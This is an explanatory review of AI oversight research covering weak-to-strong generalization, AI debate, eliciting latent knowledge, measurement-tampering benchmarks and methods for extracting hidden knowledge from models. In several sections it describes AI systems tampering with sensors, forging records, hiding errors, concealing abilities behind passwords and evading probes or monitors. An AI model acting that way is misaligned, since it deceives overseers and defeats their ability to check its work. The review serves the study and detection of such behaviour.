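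Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to reproduce, and they ran several experiments to test how much this matters.

In one experiment, researchers took the features that a language model had computed for a set of science questions. They gave the student all the features and the teacher only some, so the student could in principle copy the teacher perfectly. Trained on the teacher's labels, the student did hardly better than the teacher. When they replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

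One experiment made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the method that gives more weight to the student's own predictions, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. Another test flipped the labels of the longest questions while keeping the overall error rate the same. Students learned these mistakes much faster than those of a real small model.

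### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave a mathematical explanation for tasks where the answer is a number. They measure the distance between two sets of answers by the average squared difference. The student's distance from the teacher is called the misfit. Their theorem is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

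It has two main conditions. First, the student must choose the rule that most closely matches the teacher's labels from a convex set of possible rules, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its rules. The set is convex if training changes only a linear final layer, as in the image experiment. Second, the true rule must be in the set.

The proof is geometric, with the teacher W, the student S and the truth T as three points. S is the point of the set closest to W, and the line from S to T lies inside the set because the set is convex. If the angle at S were less than 90 degrees, a small step from S toward T would reach a point in the set closer to W than S is, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from W to T is at least the sum of the squared distances from W to S and from S to T. Rearranging this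 gives the theorem.

Suppose two cases look the same to the student, so it must give both the same answer. The right answer for both is 10, but the teacher answers 14 for one and 8 for the other. The student matches the teacher most closely by answering 11 for both.

| | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| Teacher and truth | (4² + 2²) / 2 = 10 |
| Student and teacher | (3² + 3²) / 2 = 9 |
| Student and truth | (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1 |

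The student's error is 10 − 9 = 1. The student improved on the teacher because it could not reproduce the difference between the teacher's two answers. If the teacher had answered 12 for both, the student would have too, so the misfit would have been zero and the student's error would have equaled the teacher's.

A student's disagreement with its teacher is therefore a good sign only if the student can represent the true rule. A student that cannot represent it will also disagree with its teacher, and Charikar and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for such students.

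*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the set be convex. Xu and colleagues find that a student is more likely to improve if it comes close to an average over the teacher's possible versions. Averaging would smooth out the quirks of any one version, but not an error that every version makes.

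A student can outperform its teacher even when both have exactly the same capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows this for a student trained by the same method as its teacher, but on a limited number of the teacher's labels. The labels are too few to determine an exact copy of the teacher, so the student can differ from it and end up closer to the truth.

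The student can become much more accurate than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions in which the error of a simple two-layer student network shrinks as the square of its teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. The paper also identifies conditions in which the student does not improve on its teacher.

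Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that, for another simple network, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training when data are plentiful. They observed that its performance can then get worse if training continues, as it did for Burns and colleagues' students. When data are scarce, the student fits the wrong labels as well as the right ones, and the amount of data determines whether this does harm.

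### Does a weak model resemble a person without the sensor?

In most of these results, the student improves because something prevents it from copying the teacher exactly. An observation gap often makes exact copying possible. Suppose a robot has a camera and pressure pads, and a person labels its grips from the video. The person calls a grip good whenever the fingers touch the object, but 20% of those grips are too weak to hold it. The rule "touching" matches every label, while the correct rule, "touching firmly", contradicts 20% of the labels on touching grips. The student will therefore learn "touching" unless training stops early or the correct rule is much easier to learn.

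In most of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the small models had the same input as the large ones but interpreted it less accurately. Their mistakes were scattered in ways that were hard for other models to reproduce. In the experiment most like a missing sensor, the teacher received only some of the student's features, and the student hardly improved.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may be too easy. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people think, which would make it easier for them to copy human mistakes. They may also have knowledge that was not stated in any text they read, which may be harder to bring out. Knowledge gained from an unfamiliar sensor would be an example. A network might learn from unlabeled pressure recordings that firm and weak grips differ, much as DINO learned to distinguish objects without labels. But it would still need some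 indication that this difference matters, which the person's labels don't provide.

The retinal photographs provide a rough test with human labelers. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a network on people's grades of the photographs. It did no better than the exudate rule those people mainly used, and much worse than the same network trained on grades of the depth scans. If the exudate rule is treated as the teacher, the student recovered almost none of the gap between the teacher and the network trained on depth-scan grades. This network lacked the broad knowledge of a large language model, which might have helped it.

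However, a labeler without the sensor is not always a worse teacher than a small model. For example, when a camera provides the labels for a radio network, its errors in dark rooms look random relative to the radio signal, so they do the network little lasting harm.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Several newer methods try to find and discount bad labels. Burns and colleagues trained only on the labels the teacher was most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

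*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with a systematic bias, such as one tied to the equipment that recorded the images. It proposes retraining the student on the cases it is most confident about. In a shared blind spot, this could make the student's errors worse, because a student that has learned a simple wrong rule may be very confident in it.

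*SwS* (2025) filters training problems by whether student and teacher disagree. The student, a language model already trained on mathematics problems, improved further on answers from a generally weaker teacher. The method discards problems on which the two consistently disagree and keeps those on which the teacher is reliable but the student struggles. If the student had a sensor that the teacher lacked, this filter would remove some wrong labels but would not supply the right ones. If the student had already learned the teacher's mistake, the two would agree and the filter would keep the mislabeled problem.

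*Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning when to trust a weak teacher. It also reviews earlier work, in which students trained on weak labels persistently did worse than models trained on correct labels. In some experiments, confidently wrong labels made training fail completely when the student had to work on unfamiliar data.

### Paying for a few better labels

Developers can often afford some good labels, but not enough. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between good labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. These prices are notional, and real expert labels can cost far more. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the weak labels. The student, which had 8 billion parameters, trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

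The table shows the best mixture they found for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions about everyday situations. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded shares of labels.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels | Share of the budget spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
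| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

It is best to buy only weak labels when the budget is very small, because the student learns too little from a handful of good ones, and only good labels when it is large. For budgets in between, a mix works best, because the student can learn roughly what the task is from the weak labels and then correct its mistakes using the good ones.

Burns and colleagues found something similar. Training only a final layer on correct labels gave an average accuracy of 72%. Training the whole model on weak labels first raised this to 78%, while training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

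Larger models need fewer good labels. On a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten correct examples, while even 1,024 did not reliably elicit the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge. These models had already learned the subject matter and needed only to learn what the task was, whereas a model with an unfamiliar sensor may have more to learn.

When there is an observation gap, the good labels must come from a better source of information, such as a depth scan or a pressure reading. For $257, the best mixture contains roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones. If a blind spot covers 15% of cases, about 180 of the weak labels will be wrong because of it, and only about 20 good labels will fall inside it. If it covers 1% of cases, there is a 26% chance that no good label will fall inside it.

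The choice of cases to relabel therefore matters. Mallen and Belrose tried buying good labels for the cases the student was least certain about after training on weak labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257. But a student that has copied a blind spot may be quite certain about the cases in it, so this method would tend to miss them. Choosing some cases at random, or cases where an extra sensor gives an unusual reading, would improve the developer's chance of finding the problem.

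Developers also need good labels to measure how well the finished system works. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes many people can recognize a wrong answer even though nobody can give the right one. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

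For each question with K possible answers, the developer picks one answer at random and asks the expert in that field whether it is correct. If the expert confirms it, the developer has an ordinary label. If not, the developer knows one wrong answer. A system that is right never gives the rejected answer. A system that is wrong gives it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If A is the system's accuracy and q is how often it avoids the rejected answer, then

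q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers and 300 rejections, a system that avoids the rejected answer 280 times has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 80%.

A rejection carries less information than a full answer, so developers need more rejections than ordinary labels. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections. This is 3.5 in the example above, but 71 for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 answers. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when a model assigned Japanese companies to 16 industries from their financial reports. The estimate of its accuracy from rejections alone was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Combining rejections with ordinary labels gave more stable estimates. On medical abstracts, the estimate was 69.7% with the combination and 70.4%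 with ordinary labels alone.

Yin and colleagues used the same signal to score candidate designs in an automatic search for better ways to organize language models into agents. The resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts.

The researchers simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating their verdicts from the known answers, so every verdict was correct. Real specialists may be wrong or unsure, and their fields may overlap.

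The calculation fails when all the specialists miss the same cases. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have one of four diseases, and that in 300 of them the disease leaves no sign that its specialist can recognize. All four specialists would reject those 300 patients. If the developer asks one specialist at random about each patient, the developer will get 175 confirmations and 825 rejections, including the 300 rejections of patients whose disease left no recognizable sign.

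A perfect AI system names the true disease in all 300 hidden cases, but in about 75 of them the developer will have asked the specialist who wrongly rejected it. A second system names a wrong disease in all 300, and a specialist's rejection also contradicts it in about 75. Both systems avoid the rejected answer in 750 of 825 cases, so both get an estimated accuracy of 73%, although the first is right about every patient and the second is right about only 70% of them. The confirmed cases don't distinguish the systems either, because both get all of them right.

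Asking all four specialists about the same patient would at least expose the problem. If the list of diseases is complete and every specialist rules out the diseases in their specialty, one of them must be wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest using their method for software faults, where engineers would report that a bug does not come from their part of a product. If every team clears its own part, some team must have missed the bug, though the developers still do not know which one.

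## Judges who must question a system that sees more

Sometimes no specialist, scan or extra sensor can show whether an AI system is right. The overseer then has to get the truth from the system itself, even though its training may have rewarded misleading answers. The overseer can judge a debate between two AI systems that both have the evidence, or search a system's internal computations for signs of what it has detected.

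### A debate about six pixels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements before a person picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels of the pen stroke, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels, and the player whose digit it scored higher won.

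Suppose the image is a 2 and the liar calls it a 7. The liar starts by revealing a pixel in the top stroke, which the two digits share. The honest player reveals the right-hand end of the base, where a 7 rarely has ink. The liar cannot erase that pixel or claim it is blank. It can only reveal more true pixels, perhaps from the diagonal, and those fit a 2 just as well. The honest player reveals two more pixels from the base, and the judge gives 2 the higher score.

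The effect of a pixel on an ideal judge follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds of 2 against 7 = old odds × P(pixel | 2) / P(pixel | 7).

If 40% of 2s have ink at that spot and only 2% of 7s do, one pixel moves the judge from even odds to 20 to 1. (This ignores the fact that a player chose which pixel to show.)

The table gives the share of images on which the judge reached the right answer. In the debates, an image counts toward that share only if the honest player won against all nine possible lies.

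| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar has to name a digit first, the honest player can pick pixels that contradict that digit. Otherwise, the same few pixels must rule out all nine wrong digits. The liars were also strong opponents, because both players were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations on the judge before each move.

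The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An 8 covers most of the strokes of a 5, so the ink in a 5 rarely contradicts the claim that it is an 8. To refute that claim, the honest player would have to reveal a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules did not allow this. A true pixel is hard to rebut, but it helps only if it fits one answer better than the other.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players argue in words about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal only one pixel per game. If the honest player says a spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might reply that it is a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would continue above or below that spot. They continue until they disagree about the color of a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals. The game relies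 mostly on the threat of exposure, since a player who doesn't challenge a claim about a pixel has in effect accepted it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they had only played it informally.

### Judges who cannot read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the digit with a science-fiction story. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another language model, saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. When a debater quoted the story, software showed the judge whether those exact words appeared in the text.

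For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, a setup researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% or more |

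(The last human figure comes from an earlier study that used a harder selection of questions.)

The model judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the liar could more easily make things up. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, because any free text gave the liar room to mislead. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

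A debater can also mislead with true quotations taken out of context. The opponent then has to find the passage that corrects the impression, and opponents did not always do so. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser, who had no opponent to expose the more persuasive lies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study by Michael and colleagues in which many human judges went wrong because a lone adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

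Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language models as judges on nine kinds of question. For three of these, only the debaters could read the source article. Debate helped every judge except the weakest on those questions, but all the judges did better when they could read the article themselves. When judge and debaters had the same information, as with mathematics problems, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. In these experiments, then, debate helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked.

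They see this as a limitation because future AI systems will probably also reason better than their overseers, and hiding an article does not imitate that. But the main problem for an overseer without the right sensor is missing information, so the reading experiments are the more relevant ones.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as an AI system normally would. On the questions with an article, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges found its wrong choices about as convincing as its right ones, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced the mistakes. When the adviser had an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

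Both studies used debaters that were already trained to be honest, and neither trained them on the judges' verdicts. A model under more pressure to win might lie better. The type of judge may matter too. The result in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that experiments with weak model judges may underrate debate for people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about model judges, but its judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. It also describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). Debate held up best against a stronger opponent in that comparison, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

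### When there is nothing to quote

Unlike a story, an image is not made of words that a judge can understand. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had a text-only language model judge debates between models that could see an image. Each debater described the image and defended the answer it had given on its own. The judge checked, among other things, whether each debater's arguments were consistent with its own description.

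The four debating models took part only on questions where two of them disagreed. On those questions, the models alone were right 30.7% to 55.0% of the time. The judge was right 46.5% to 59.9% of the time after questioning one model, and 58.6% to 60.5% after a debate. Debate therefore raised accuracy much more for the weakest model than for the strongest, which gained 5.5 percentage points.

These figures are less impressive than they may appear. Nearly half of the debates concerned yes/no questions, where one of two disagreeing models must be right, so a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The judge was also a larger model than the debaters and may have solved some problems itself once it had a description. The method cannot detect when both debaters misread an image in the same way, because they then agree and no debate takes place.

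The judge's verdicts were still good enough to train on. Adhikari and Lapata trained an older vision model on the judge's written reasoning, and the model's average accuracy on kinds of question it had not trained on rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training the model instead on reasoning from sessions with a single adviser lowered its accuracy to 43.4%.

Consistency is weaker evidence than a verified quotation. Suppose one model gives the number on a road sign as 40 and the other gives it as 60, and each repeats its number in its description and every argument. Both are consistent, so the judge has to guess. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that invents details can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge a partial view of the image.

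A partial view of a raw signal, such as a recording of radio reflections, would not be enough for a judge to evaluate a claim about it. A debater could reveal one number from the recording, and software could confirm that the number is genuine. But the judge would not know whether that number is more likely with a person behind the wall or without one. For this judge, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the number does not change the odds. The judge in the digit game could use a pixel because it had learned from labeled examples how pixels relate to digits. To learn how radio reflections relate to people, a judge would need correctly labeled recordings, which the overseer may not have.

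Debate can still reduce a large question to a small one. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a long range. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number that the judge can test. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million.

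The same procedure would reduce a dispute over ten thousand pressure readings to a single reading in 14 steps. The judge can settle a dispute about how many readings exceed a certain level by looking at that reading, but to decide whether the grip will hold the ball, the judge also needs to know what level is enough.

An experiment can sometimes supply that knowledge. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about physics could use experimental data as evidence, as debates about stories use quotations. For example, two debaters who disagree about a grip could each predict what the pressure pads will record when the robot lifts its hand. The judge can compare the predictions with the new readings without understanding either. This works only if the debaters predict different readings and the robot can safely try the lift.

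People may also reject a correct argument because it conflicts with what they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, choosing people who are good at judging, or taking a majority vote, though a vote won't help if most of the judges share the same mistaken belief. They also want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question is too hard to settle, although debate would become useless if that argument always won.

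### A diamond that looks safe on camera

Debaters also have to explain what they have detected in terms the judge can follow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that an AI system may hold information that no such explanation would reveal. Their example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterward. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best.

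Some actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a good copy, or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video would still look perfect, so people would rate it highly. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that if corrupting a sensor is easier than reaching the real goal, a powerful system may corrupt the sensor instead. The system would then gain approval by controlling what people see, like the software agent that hid its error messages.

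To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering, and in this limited sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

This reasoning applies best to systems that learn to predict what their sensors will record. A robot that predicts its next pressure readings has to represent how firmly it is holding the ball. A classifier trained only to repeat people's labels may never represent this, in which case a reporter would have no such information to report.

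The obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple situations where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into an answer. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Where the diamond is | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
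|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | In the room | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect copy | Gone | In the room | Gone | In the room |

If the training data contains only situations like those in the first two rows, both reporters match every label, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. If some cases like the third get into the data, the human simulator matches more of the labels.

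Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred known software flaws, an observer may not think to check for it. A reporter that imitates the observer will then get the case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws, will still match the label. That reporter will fail later if the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

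AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, could teach people such facts, and labels based on this knowledge would rule out more bad reporters. Christiano and colleagues reply that explaining a discovery may take far more computing power than using it. A network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before any system can explain why they fold that way. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed human the developer can train and still miss what only the predictor has learned.

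People might instead adopt the predictor's own way of modeling the world. This could fail too, because that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "room". Labelers couldn't then use it to answer the question they care about.

The argument describes how training could produce a human simulator but doesn't show that it would, and a direct translator might turn out to be easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues accept this. They still reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, because a method that works on today's systems might stop working on more capable ones before anyone has a replacement. Some evidence supports their concern, since the retinal network trained on people's grades had apparently learned little beyond the graders' own rule.

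Another response is to install more cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues support using independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because overseers would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

### Telling real success from faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into four sets of test data. Each case has several measurements meant to show whether something good happened. The measurements are all correct in the *trusted* cases, but something may have tampered with them in the *untrusted* cases, and the developer does not know which of those cases are affected.

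One set uses short computer programs that simulate the vault. The code adds, removes or replaces objects, and three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are and whether a printed list includes a diamond. In one case, the code removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because it leaves an equally hard rock and alters the other two checks so that they always come out positive. This set's training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fakes like this.

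The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tested methods for separating real successes from fakes among the cases where every measurement was positive, and scored each method by its AUC. As an upper bound, they trained a model on the true answers, which they had because they had built the data.

| Test data | Example of a fake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs about a vault | The diamond is gone, but all three checks are positive | Four methods did much better than simple baselines |
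| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | The AI forges a bank's website and transaction records | The best method beat the baselines but was far from the ceiling |
| Texts edited according to rules | Unrelated edits imitate the effect of the rule in question | The best method beat the baselines but was not near the ceiling |
| Programs with tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and passes because the tests add equal numbers | No method closed much of the gap between the baselines and the ceiling |

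(For the vault programs, the paper says in one place that the four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that they did not.)

The best method on the stories used examples of failed tampering. If the hardness check is positive and the printed list is not, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish these conflicting cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive, since successful tampering may involve some of the same internal patterns as failed tampering.

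This requires some tampering attempts to fail, because a system that always tampered with every sensor successfully would leave no conflicting measurements to learn from. The edited texts and the programs with tests lacked clear traces of failed attempts, which Roger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Another method removes the misleading signal before looking for the true one. Let **h** be the list of internal numbers for a case, and let **n** be the direction, with length 1, in which cases with all measurements positive differ on average from the others. The method replaces **h** with

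**h** − (**h** · **n**)**n**,

which removes what a linear formula could use to tell whether all the measurements were positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted cases. The hope is that the probe has to use whatever else the model has computed about the diamond. On the vault programs, this method did best when fakes were common compared with real successes.

Probes trained on trusted cases can also do worse than chance. On the stories, some had an AUC below 0.5, so they tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real successes. A developer who could test only on trusted cases would not have noticed.

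*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that announced the benchmark, calls tampering detection probably the most important and tractable part of the wider problem. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objects that for most important tasks, nobody can construct measurements robust and redundant enough for this approach. The objection is weaker for a robot, which can have cameras, joint sensors and pressure pads, than for a satellite that measures methane in only one way.

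The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more general check based on how a prediction arises. If the model usually predicts that a diamond will be visible because the diamond is there, a prediction that arises differently is suspect. A detector can learn what the model's internal activity looks like in trusted cases and flag departures from it.

EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a test on language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and by an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A simple detector separated the two kinds of processing with an average AUC of 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) covers more kinds of unusual behavior. Its detectors sometimes worked very well, but the results were inconsistent and depended heavily on the task. A system that found a new and better way to protect the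 diamond would also set off the alarm, because an unusual process is not necessarily a bad one.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

More recent work tries to extract particular facts that language models withhold. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models with an implanted secret, such as the user's gender, which they use but do not state. Because a model must represent the secret somewhere to use it, the researchers compared its internal numbers with those it uses to represent individual words. A close match can reveal a word that the model has in effect computed but left out of its answer. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal numbers down into features that are easier to interpret.

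A different method disturbs the model while it answers. At one layer, researchers replace the internal numbers **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + **ε**,

where **ε** is random noise. The hope is that the noise disrupts the habit of concealment before it destroys the knowledge. The auditor, who may be another AI model, reads the resulting answers and looks for the secret.

Researchers can also try to make a model more honest by changing its internal activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) recorded a model's activations for two contrasting responses, subtracted one set from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered new questions. Adding too much of the difference made the answers worse in general. The models had learned to suppress certain real facts, so the test did not depend on planted secrets.

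Developers can also train a model to reveal what it can do. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes work by Ryd and colleagues on models that hid their abilities, some of which performed well only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers trained these models on worked examples from a weaker model, then used reinforcement learning with the weaker model as grader. This recovered almost all of the hidden performance. The result is encouraging for weak overseers, but it relied on the weaker model giving useful grades. If the grader has a blind spot, training can reward answers that merely look right to it, as with the human simulator.

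The same paper objects that researchers have tested these methods on models not built to resist them. A model that had learned to hide information from a probe might store it in a form the probe does not detect. Training a model to satisfy the probe could unintentionally teach it to do this, because the model can succeed either by being honest or by changing how it represents a lie. The software agent adapted to its fixed monitor in a similar way.

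Secrets that can be put into words are also easier to extract than knowledge from an unfamiliar sensor. An auditor who extracts the word "female" knows what the model was hiding. A pattern in the internal numbers of a neural network that reads radio signals may correspond to a person behind furniture, to the furniture itself or to nothing that people have a name for. A probe can connect the pattern to a human concept only if the developer already knows the answer in some cases. As with the probes for race, the developer would still have to test whether the network's decisions depend on the pattern.

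Developers can get an independent check by keeping a whole type of sensor out of training, an idea discussed in *some hacky elk ideas*. For example, they could train a robot's reporter without the pressure pads, then compare its answers about the grip with the pads' readings. A reporter that imitates people watching video would fail this check whenever a weak grip looks firm on video. The check works best if fooling the held-back sensor takes different work from fooling the others. If the robot can make the pads record a firm grip as easily as it can make the video show one, the pads' readings will agree with the false answer.
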